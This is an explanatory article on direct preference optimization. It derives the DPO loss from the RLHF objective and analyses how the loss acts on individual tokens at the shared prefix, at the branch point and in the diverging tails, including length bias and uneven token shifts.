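# Direct preference optimization: how its loss compares two completions token by token, and why the comparison weakens when they diverge

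## From human comparisons to the DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another AI model has judged one answer better than the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that helped turn raw text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. DPO removes the separate model that scores answers in RLHF and the reinforcement learning that follows.

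Each human judgment compares two whole texts, but a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers disagree about how much a judgment of whole texts can teach the model about individual tokens, especially when the two texts have little in common. The answer depends on the exact form of the DPO loss, the quantity that training reduces.

### Probabilities, demonstrations and preferences

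A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt and any text after it, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The text generated after the prompt is called a completion.

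The chain rule of probability extends these next-token probabilities to whole completions. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a completion of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ for its token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before that position. Then

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a short completion probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the completion has a probability of 0.09, their product. Longer texts have very small probabilities. A completion of a hundred tokens at 0.5 each has a probability of less than one in $10^{30}$. Researchers therefore use log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of these numbers, and add them instead of multiplying. The three-token completion has a log-probability of about −2.41. The symbol $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where it stands for a policy, a rule that gives probabilities to actions.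 Here the policy is the language model in training, and its action is the completion.

A model pretrained only on large amounts of text continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which such a model, asked for the capital of France, may respond with further questions about Germany and Italy. The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good completions and adjust the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of those completions, token by token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT models were trained at this stage on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.

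*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a weakness of training by imitation. Supervised fine-tuning does not distinguish serious errors, such as an invented fact, from harmless ones, such as an unexpected synonym. It also pushes the model toward every demonstration, including the poor ones. Training on comparisons can avoid both problems, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one.

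A preference pair records one such comparison as a prompt $x$, a chosen completion $y_c$ and a rejected completion $y_r$. Stiennon and colleagues showed people Reddit posts with two candidate summaries of each, asked which was better, and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. The judgments were noisy. The hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The label applies to the completion as a whole, and nobody marks which sentence or word decided the choice.

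### The older route through a reward model

To learn from noisy comparisons, researchers need a formula that links the quality of two items to the chance that a judge prefers one of them. RLHF and DPO both normally use the formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength, and the chance that item 1 beats item 2 equals the strength of item 1 divided by the sum of the two strengths. With strengths of 3 and 1, item 1 wins three times in four. If each strength is the exponential of a score $r$, which can be any number, the formula becomes

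$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Because only the difference between the scores matters, adding 100 to both leaves the probability unchanged. The DPO derivation depends on this property.

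In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. They usually take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and add a small layer that outputs one number, the score of a prompt together with a completion. They then train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

on average over the pairs. Because the formula leaves the general level of the scores undetermined, Stiennon and colleagues fixed it by hand after training, shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

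Reinforcement learning follows. The policy writes completions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the policy so that high-scoring completions become more likely. Left to itself, this process would drift toward any odd text that happened to get a high score. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, which is the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The full objective, for prompts $x$ from the training set, is

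$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}$ means the average over completions drawn from the policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over those same completions. It is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

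The procedure works, but it is complicated and takes a lot of computation. The policy must generate fresh text throughout training because the objective averages over the policy's own output. Sampled tokens are discrete, so they don't vary smoothly with the policy's parameters as ordinary gradient training requires, which is why the procedure uses reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues' PPO setup needed four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a network that estimated the expected reward of unfinished text.

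### Deriving the loss

Rafailov and colleagues started from the same objective and asked what its best possible policy looks like. Earlier work had already given the answer for any reward function. First put the reward and the penalty under one average, then divide by $-\beta$, which turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big( \log \pi(y \mid x) - \big( \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + r(x,y)/\beta \big) \Big).$$

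Now define a new distribution, in which each completion has its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x).$$

The divisor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms of this definition gives $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + r(x,y)/\beta = \log \pi^*(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)$. With that substitution the objective becomes

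$$\min_{\pi}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy. By Gibbs' inequality, the KL term is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, the reference model reweighted by reward.

As a recipe this is nearly useless. Computing $Z(x)$ requires a sum over every possible completion, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are around $10^{470}$ completions of length 100 alone. Rafailov and colleagues instead read the equation backwards. If the reward determines the best policy, then the best policy also determines the reward, up to one unknown term. To state this compactly, define the log-ratio of a completion as its log-probability under a policy $\pi$ minus its log-probability under the reference model:

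$$h_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Rearranging the equation for $\pi^*$ then gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, h_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The troublesome quantity is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. Both completions in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only their difference. The term cancels:

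$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big( \beta\, h_{\pi^*}(x,y_c) - \beta\, h_{\pi^*}(x,y_r) \big).$$

The probability of a human choice now depends on nothing except two language models, both of which can evaluate any given text. What remains is to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters, and to fit those parameters in the same way as a reward model's, by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. The result is the DPO loss:

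$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\Big( \log \sigma\big( \beta\, h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_c) - \beta\, h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_r) \big) \Big).$$

The average is now over a fixed dataset, so the policy doesn't need to generate completions during training. The implicit reward of a completion, written $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$, is beta times its log-ratio under the policy being trained. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen completion minus that of the rejected one, and it is the entire expression in the bracket after $\sigma$.

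Rafailov and colleagues proved that every reward function is equivalent to one written as beta times a log-ratio, provided the reference model gives every completion a probability above zero. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone. They produce the same preferences and the same best policy, so comparisons can't distinguish them and the difference doesn't matter for training a policy. Within each family of equivalent rewards, exactly one has the log-ratio form. It also follows that any policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, so DPO needs no second stage to find the policy after fitting the reward.

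The equivalence with RLHF holds only between ideal solutions, assuming that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the policy can represent any distribution. With a finite dataset, the loss directly constrains the implicit reward only on the completions in the data. For every other completion, the implicit reward depends on how the network generalizes.

### What the reference model and beta do

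Because the loss subtracts the reference log-probabilities, no pair counts as already learned when training starts. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen completion a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −35, perhaps because the rejected answer is shorter. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero, the margin is zero and the predicted chance of the human choice is 0.5. Every pair therefore starts with a loss of about 0.69, however much the raw probabilities differ.

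Suppose training moves the policy's log-probabilities to −38 and −36. The log-ratios are now +2 and −1. With a beta of 0.1, the margin is 0.3, the predicted chance of the human choice rises to 0.57 and the loss falls to 0.55. The policy still gives the rejected completion about seven times the probability of the chosen one, but DPO counts the pair as correctly ranked because the policy has moved in the right direction from its starting point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, explains that without this correction for the starting point, a preference loss could reward completions for already being likely, when the aim is to reward the change made by training.

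The derivation works with any reference model that gives every completion nonzero probability. In the published recipe, though, the reference model also generates the completions that people compare. Rafailov and colleagues used the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference whenever they had it. For public datasets whose source model was unavailable, they fine-tuned a model on the chosen completions so that the reference would be closer to the text in the pairs.

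Beta enters the loss as a plain multiplier, but it is the same constant that weighted the KL penalty in the original objective. The formula for $\pi^*$ shows its effect most clearly. Take two completions that the reference model finds equally likely and whose rewards differ by 1. With a beta of 1, the best policy favors the better completion by a factor of 2.7. With a beta of 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. The smaller beta is, the further the best policy moves from the reference model for the same difference in reward.

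Inside the loss, a smaller beta likewise requires a larger gap between the two completions' log-ratios to reach the same margin. For a margin of 2, the chosen completion's log-ratio must exceed the rejected one's by 4 with a beta of 0.5, and by 20 with a beta of 0.1. A gap of 20 corresponds to a shift in relative odds of nearly 500 million to one. If both completions are 200 tokens long, however, it takes a change of only 0.05 in each token's log-probability, upward in the chosen completion and downward in the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. Lambert notes that the best value depends on the model and the data.

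### The gradient, read in words

Training follows the gradient of the loss, the list of its slopes with respect to every parameter. Let $u$ be the margin. The slope of $-\log \sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and the reference model is frozen, so its terms contribute nothing. Write $g_c$ for the gradient of the chosen completion's log-probability under the policy and $g_r$ for that of the rejected one. For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

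$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, w\, ( g_c - g_r ), \qquad w = \sigma\big( \hat r_\theta(x,y_r) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_c) \big).$$

Each training step moves against the gradient, so the first term in the bracket pushes the chosen completion's log-probability up, as supervised fine-tuning would, and the second pushes the rejected completion's log-probability down. The two log-probabilities may not both move that way after the step, because both depend on the same parameters.

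The weight $w$ scales the update for each pair. It is the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the rejected completion beats the preferred one. At the start of training, $w$ is 0.5 for every pair. It rises to 0.95 if the policy ranks a pair wrongly by a margin of 3, and falls to 0.05 if the policy ranks it correctly by the same margin. Pairs therefore contribute less to training once the policy has learned them. A single weight for the pair multiplies both halves of the bracket, so it does not depend on where in either text the difference in quality lies.

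Rafailov and colleagues found that the weight matters in practice when they tried raising the chosen completion's log-probability and lowering the rejected one's without it. A rejected completion's log-probability has no lower bound, so training can keep lowering it indefinitely. On summarization, the resulting model broke down, and the sample outputs in their appendix consist largely of the word "when" repeated.

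### The 2023 experiments

The original tests of DPO used models of up to 6 billion parameters, small by later standards, on three tasks.

For the sentiment task, Rafailov and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 to continue the openings of film reviews with positive text. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so they could measure directly how much reward each method gained for a given distance from the reference model. Over 22 training runs with different settings, DPO gained more reward than PPO at every distance, even when PPO had access to the classifier's own scores. This is the cleanest of the comparisons because it tests both methods on the objective they share, although a small classifier's score is very different from human taste.

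The summarization task used Reddit posts and the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected. GPT-4, as judge, chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summary 58% of the time. On news articles, which were absent from both methods' training data, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones 36% of the time, against 26% for PPO.

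The dialogue experiment was a weaker test against PPO. The team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on a public dataset of 170,000 conversations, and DPO improved on the chosen answers in the test set. They also evaluated a publicly available PPO-trained model, but found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat the base version of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. DPO roughly matched the compute-intensive method they used as a substitute for PPO, which drew 128 answers for each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

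DPO was widely adopted because of these results and its simplicity. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert lists Zephyr-β (October 2023) and, later, Llama 3 Instruct among the models trained with DPO or a variant. In later comparisons, however, reinforcement learning has tended to perform slightly better.

### A constraint on the difference alone

The cancellation that makes DPO practical also means that its loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so both can rise or fall by the same amount without changing it. In the example above, training moved the chosen completion's log-probability from −40 to −38 and the rejected one's from −35 to −36, for a loss of 0.55. If training had moved them to −42 and −40 instead, the log-ratios would be −2 and −5. Their difference would still be 3, so the margin, the loss and the weight on the next step would all be the same, even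 though the chosen completion would have become less likely than before training.

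## What the loss does at each token

Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, the log-ratio of a completion is a sum with one term per token. For the token at position $t$ of the chosen completion, that term is

$$a^c_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_{c,t} \mid x, y_{c,<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{c,t} \mid x, y_{c,<t}).$$

The rejected completion has terms $a^r_t$ of the same form. If the chosen completion has $T_c$ tokens and the rejected one $T_r$, the margin is

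$$u = \beta\left( \sum_{t=1}^{T_c} a^c_t \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T_r} a^r_t \right).$$

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, describe DPO as giving each token a weight of 1. The loss uses only four totals for each pair: the log-probabilities of the two completions under the policy and under the reference model. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, writes the loss in four lines of code that take these four numbers as inputs.

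Equal coefficients don't produce equal effects, however. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* that a token's gradient also depends on the text before it and on parameters that all tokens share. A token's effect depends heavily on whether it comes before or after the point where the two completions diverge.

The shared prefix of a pair is the run of opening tokens that both completions have in common, and it is empty if their first tokens differ. The branch point is the first position where the tokens differ. Each completion's tail is everything after the branch point.

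Suppose a user asks how to store cut basil. The chosen completion is "Keep it in fresh water" and the rejected one is "Keep it cold and dry", which is bad advice because cold blackens the leaves. The table treats each word as one token and omits the end-of-text token. It shows invented probabilities under the reference model and under the policy partway through training.

| Part | Chosen token | Reference → policy | Log-ratio | Rejected token | Reference → policy | Log-ratio |
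|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | Keep | 0.20 → 0.25 | +0.223 | Keep | 0.20 → 0.25 | +0.223 |
| Prefix | it | 0.50 → 0.55 | +0.095 | it | 0.50 → 0.55 | +0.095 |
| Branch | in | 0.30 → 0.40 | +0.288 | cold | 0.30 → 0.20 | −0.405 |
| Tail | fresh | 0.10 → 0.12 | +0.182 | and | 0.50 → 0.45 | −0.105 |
| Tail | water | 0.80 → 0.84 | +0.049 | dry | 0.05 → 0.03 | −0.511 |

### The shared prefix cancels

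At each position in the shared prefix, both completions have the same token after the same text, so the policy and the reference model each give that token the same probability in both completions. "Keep" adds 0.223 to each sum and "it" adds 0.095, and these terms cancel when one sum is subtracted from the other. They would still cancel if the policy had made "Keep" ten times less likely.

The prefix terms in $g_c$ and $g_r$ cancel for the same reason. The gradient of a token's log-probability depends on the token, the text before it and the model's parameters, which are all the same for both completions, so the terms are equal for every parameter. If two 300-token solutions to a math problem differ only in their last token, the first 299 terms cancel and the loss acts directly only on the choice of the last token.

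The probabilities of prefix tokens can still change, because an update meant for later tokens alters parameters that also determine the prefix probabilities. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) derives this for simplified models. If training can adjust the predictions at each position independently, a small DPO step leaves the prefix probabilities unchanged. If all positions share a final layer, the update at the branch point also changes the prefix probabilities. The change is the same in both completions, so it cancels out of the margin.

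### The branch point compares two alternatives

Before a language model produces probabilities, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$\pi(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \log \pi(v) = z_v - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

At the branch point the text so far is still the same in both completions. "In" and "cold" are thus two candidates for the same position, with logits from the same list and the same normalizing sum. When one log-probability is subtracted from the other, the normalizing sum disappears:

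$$\log \pi_\theta(\text{in}) - \log \pi_\theta(\text{cold}) = z_{\text{in}} - z_{\text{cold}}.$$

The branch point's contribution to the margin is therefore beta times the change in the gap between two logits since training began. In the example, the reference model gives both words a probability of 0.3, so the gap starts at zero. The policy gives them 0.4 and 0.2, so the gap becomes $\log 2$, or 0.693. If both completions ended here, a beta of 0.1 would give a margin of 0.069, a loss of about 0.659 and a pair weight $w$ of about 0.483, so the policy would have learned only a little of this preference.

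The slope of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability. With respect to any other token's logit, the slope is minus that other token's probability. For "in", this gives +0.6 on its own logit and −0.2 on the logit of "cold". For "cold", it gives +0.8 on its own logit and −0.4 on the logit of "in". Subtracting the second set from the first leaves exactly +1 on "in" and −1 on "cold". A third word with a probability of 0.1 has a slope of −0.1 in both sets, so the two cancel and its logit gets no gradient.

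These values don't depend on the two probabilities. The loss scales them by $\beta w$, which is about 0.048 here, and each training step raises the chosen token's logit and lowers the rejected token's by the same amount. Yuan and colleagues calculated that when training can move the logits directly, the chosen branch token's log-probability rises in proportion to $1 - p_c + p_r$, where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the policy's probabilities for the chosen and rejected branch tokens. This factor is 0.8 in the example and can never be negative. By the same calculation, the rejected token's log-probability falls in proportion to $1 + p_c - p_r$, or 1.2.

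Positions in a real network share parameters, which complicates the picture, but the contrast still appeared in a small test. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 on pairs of sentences that differed only in a middle word, "positive" or "negative". The gradients for those two words pointed in opposing directions. The gradients for the identical words were far more alike, and some pointed in almost the same direction.

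### In the tails nothing cancels exactly

After the branch point, the policy predicts the two completions' tokens from different preceding text. "Fresh" follows "Keep it in", while "and" follows "Keep it cold". Each context has its own logits and normalizing sum, so the difference between the two words' log-probabilities no longer measures a choice between them. The loss raises the probability of "fresh" in its context and lowers the probability of "and" in the other, combining the two only through the completions' totals.

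With both tails included, the difference between the two log-ratios grows from 0.693 to 1.540. The chosen tail adds 0.231, and the rejected tail adds 0.616 because its log-ratio is negative and the formula subtracts it. The margin rises to 0.154, the loss falls to 0.619, and the pair weight falls to 0.462. The tails are only two words each, but together they contribute more than the branch point, even though the bad advice in the rejected answer is the word "cold".

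Once the two completions diverge, using the same word again doesn't by itself restore the cancellation. The loss pushes up the probability of a comma in the chosen tail and pushes down the probability of a comma in the rejected tail, but each comma has a different context. The GPT-2 test suggests that the two gradients largely offset each other when the contexts are very similar, but there is no reason to expect this when the contexts are unrelated.

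Such repeated words make up much of the text in a typical pair. Saini and colleagues studied HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human choices between assistant replies. They found that 69 distinct tokens, mostly function words, punctuation and formatting marks, make up 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the tokens shared by the two replies in a pair.

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) observe in *GAW-PO* that a rejected answer is rarely wrong throughout. It may contain valid facts or correct intermediate calculations, and DPO lowers the log-probability of those tokens along with that of the mistakes. Researchers have proposed weighting tokens differently to address this.

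### How hard the loss pushes one token

In the tails, each token's gradient stands on its own, so its size is easy to work out. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) gives the exact slope of the DPO loss on the logit of any vocabulary entry $v$ at position $t$ of the chosen completion:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial z_v} = -\beta w \big( \mathbb{1}(v = y_{c,t}) - \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{c,<t}) \big).$$

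The symbol $\mathbb{1}(v = y_{c,t})$ equals 1 for the token that appears in the text and 0 for every other vocabulary entry. The expression changes sign for the rejected completion. The factor $\beta w$ is the same for every token in the pair, so only the bracketed term can make the updates differ in size.

Let $p$ be the policy's probability for the token in the text. The bracket is $1-p$ for that token and minus its own probability for each alternative. Since the alternatives' probabilities add up to $1-p$, the absolute values in the bracket sum to

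$$(1-p) + (1-p) = 2(1-p).$$

This sum of absolute values is the L1 norm of the gradient on the logits. It is close to zero for a token to which the policy gives a probability near 1, and close to 2 for a very unlikely token. In the chosen tail of the basil example, it is 1.76 for "fresh" and 0.32 for "water". In the rejected tail, it is 1.10 for "and" and 1.94 for "dry". DPO pushes "dry" about six times as hard as "water" because the policy gave "dry" a lower probability. The calculation does not consider whether either word was a good choice. An important error may well have a low probability, but so may a rare name or a harmless, unusual turn of phrase.

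The factor $2(1-p)$ shrinks as a chosen token becomes more likely, so the push on that token fades. For a rejected token, the factor grows toward 2 as the token becomes less likely, so the push weakens only if the pair weight $w$ falls.

To make "dry" less likely, a training step lowers its logit and raises the logits of all other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. Most of the increase therefore goes to tokens that were already likely after "Keep it cold and". The pair contains no evidence that these tokens would make a better answer.

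This result applies to the logits, but training changes the parameters. Dutulescu and colleagues, who derive the same norm, note that rescaling it to a fixed size would not make every token's parameter gradient the same size, because that gradient also depends on how strongly each parameter affects the logits at that position. Two tokens with the same probability can therefore change the parameters by different amounts. They still expect surprising tokens to dominate the summed gradient, since confident predictions contribute almost nothing.

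Surprise also varies with position. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) reports that models predict later tokens in a response more confidently than earlier ones, with confidence values of up to 0.9, and that preference training changes the earlier tokens more. The larger change in early tokens is what we would expect from the formula, although other features of those tokens might contribute.

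However, there are so many later tokens that their small pushes add up. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of answers graded by GPT-4, Huang and colleagues measured an average length of 269 tokens for chosen completions and 235 for rejected ones. If a pair of that size branches at its first token and every later token has a probability of 0.9, each later token has a push of only 0.2, but together they come to about 100. The two branch tokens have a combined push of 2. In this example, nearly all of the direct pressure on the logits therefore falls after the two texts diverge. These totals don't measure the final change in the model, because pushes at different positions can reinforce or offset one another in the shared parameters.

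### Longer completions produce larger sums

The margin adds token log-ratios without dividing by the number of tokens, so very small shifts can add up to a large total over a long completion. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in an average UltraFeedback pair by 0.01. The chosen completion's log-ratio becomes 2.69 and the rejected one's 2.35. With a beta of 0.1, the margin is 0.034, half of what the branch point contributes in the basil example. Every token shifted by the same amount, so this margin comes entirely from the chosen completion being longer.

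The loss in *Limite 1B* (2026), a language model's technical report, averages rewards over tokens instead of summing them, as other length-normalized losses do. The report's reason is that when two responses differ in length, part of the gap between their summed rewards reflects length instead of quality.

Because the loss sums over tokens, a longer completion tends to have an implicit reward of larger magnitude, but that reward can be negative. If training lowered every token's log-probability by 0.01, the longer chosen completion would have the lower implicit reward and the margin would be −0.034. If a text's log-ratios are a mix of positive and negative values, many of them cancel and the total grows more slowly than the length. The direction also depends on which completion is longer, and that varies with how developers built the pairs. In a second dataset, where both answers came from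 the model about to be trained, Huang and colleagues found that the rejected answers were slightly longer, at 366 tokens against 357.

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) argues that this summation itself makes DPO depend on length, in addition to any length bias in the data. The two causes are hard to separate because preferred answers tend to be longer. The paper cites an analysis in which DPO-trained models wrote answers almost twice as long as those in the training data.

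Measurements of the implicit reward support a narrower version of the claim. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) tested how well an answer's length predicted its implicit reward. It found little or no correlation on answers like those in the training data, but on the trained policy's own answers, length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward. If summation always rewarded length, the correlation should have appeared in both sets of answers.

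The definition of the log-ratio explains part of this difference. When a policy samples its own text, it tends to pick tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the reference model does. The average log-ratio at each position is then a KL divergence, which cannot be negative, so on average the total rises with every extra token. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also connects the length effect to the KL divergence that longer texts accumulate. For completions from a fixed dataset, the total need not rise with length, because positive and negative log-ratios can offset each other.

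The effect is large when developers use the implicit reward to choose between a model's own answers. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) ranked sampled answers this way to create new preference pairs. The winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones; with a length penalty, they were 21 characters shorter. The paper attributes the bias mainly to human annotators' preference for longer answers, but its measurements fit either explanation, or both.

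### How unevenly trained models shift

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how far DPO moves individual tokens. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback with several values of beta. For the one based on Mistral 7B, they averaged the token log-ratio of each vocabulary entry over a validation set.

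Token probabilities had generally fallen, but a small share of the vocabulary had moved much further than the rest, and that share grew as beta decreased. The researchers illustrate the largest shifts with an average log-ratio of −10, which means that a token has become about 22,000 times less likely.

Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end-of-text token lost the most probability. With a smaller beta, its probability fell further and the models' answers generally became longer. At a beta of 0.01, the Mistral model's answers were about 75% longer on average than before DPO. This links the longer answers to the lower probability of the end-of-text token. Each completion contains that token only once, but its probability at every earlier position determines how likely the text is to continue.

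The loss allows such uneven shifts because it uses only the sum of each completion's token log-ratios. A single rejected token with a log-ratio of −10 adds as much to the margin as a hundred rejected tokens at −0.1 each. With a beta of 0.1, that token adds 1, about 14 times as much as the branch point in the basil example. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO's constraint on whole completions does not effectively prevent extreme changes to single tokens.

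They also found a reason to accept larger shifts. The trained Mistral model gave the better answer the higher raw probability in only 49.5% of validation pairs at a beta of 0.1, compared with 70.4% at 0.005, so reversing the model's original rankings required a weak constraint. Yet GPT-4 rated its answers highest at 0.01 and lower at 0.005, where the second model broke down completely. The researchers think the extreme token shifts partly explain why DPO is so sensitive to beta.

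They did not test larger models. They also averaged over every context in which a token occurs, and these averages cannot show whether the tokens that moved furthest were the ones that made an answer better or worse.

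## Whether token log-ratios measure the quality of each token

The uneven shifts that Liu and colleagues measured would be desirable if the tokens that moved furthest were the ones that made an answer better or worse. A theoretical argument in *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) implies that, under ideal training, the log-ratios do track quality in this way. The paper rederives the DPO loss by treating each token as an action, whereas the original derivation treats the whole completion as a single action. Each token's log-ratio then measures how much that token improved the completion's prospects.

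### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a sequence of decisions in terms of states, actions and rewards. In text generation, the state $s_t$ is the prompt together with the tokens written so far, $(x, y_{<t})$. The action is the next token $y_t$, which is appended to the text to form the next state $s_{t+1}$. The process stops at the end-of-text token. Each token may receive a reward $r(s_t, y_t)$, and the reward of a completion is the sum over its tokens. RLHF with a reward model is the special case in which only the last token receives a reward.

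As before, the policy should collect as much reward as possible, minus the KL penalty. The value $V^*(s)$ of a state is the most that a policy can expect to collect from that point on, after the penalty. The value of a finished text is zero. The Q-value also takes into account the choice of the next token. It is what the policy can expect if it writes $y_t$ now and continues as well as possible:

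$$Q^*(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

The middle term is the reference model's part of the KL penalty. A standard result gives the best policy under such a penalty:

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t) = e^{(Q^*(s_t, y_t) - V^*(s_t))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s_t) = \beta \log \sum_{v} e^{Q^*(s_t, v)/\beta}.$$

This is the softmax function again. A language model's logits, multiplied by beta, can therefore serve as Q-values.

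### What a token's implicit reward equals at the optimum

Taking logarithms of the best policy gives $\beta \log \pi^*(y_t \mid s_t) = Q^*(s_t, y_t) - V^*(s_t)$. Substituting the expression for $Q^*$ and moving the reference term to the left gives the central result:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

On the left is the token's implicit reward. On the right is its immediate reward plus the change in expected future value.

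In the basil example, suppose that every answer beginning "Keep it in" earns a reward of 1 at its last token, that every answer beginning "Keep it cold" earns 0, and that the reference model chooses between "in" and "cold" with equal probability. With a beta of 1, the value of the state "Keep it" is $\log(0.5e + 0.5)$, or 0.62. Writing "in" raises the value to 1, so its implicit reward is +0.38. Writing "cold" lowers the value to 0, so its implicit reward is −0.62. No later word changes the outcome, so every later word has an implicit reward of zero. The best policy's log-ratios therefore place all the credit or blame on the word that decided the outcome, even though the reward is given only at the last token.

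To get back to the DPO loss, add up the central result over a completion. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, y_t) - V^*(s_1).$$

The state $s_1$ is the prompt alone, and its value is the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ from the first derivation. This term cancels when we compare two completions of the same prompt, which gives the DPO loss.

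The argument assumes that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to summed token rewards, and that the policy is the exact optimum. Both completions must also start from the same prompt and run to the end-of-text token, because a completion that stops early would leave an unknown value in the sum. The two completions don't need to resemble each other after the prompt, so the argument is a serious defence of DPO on pairs that diverge.

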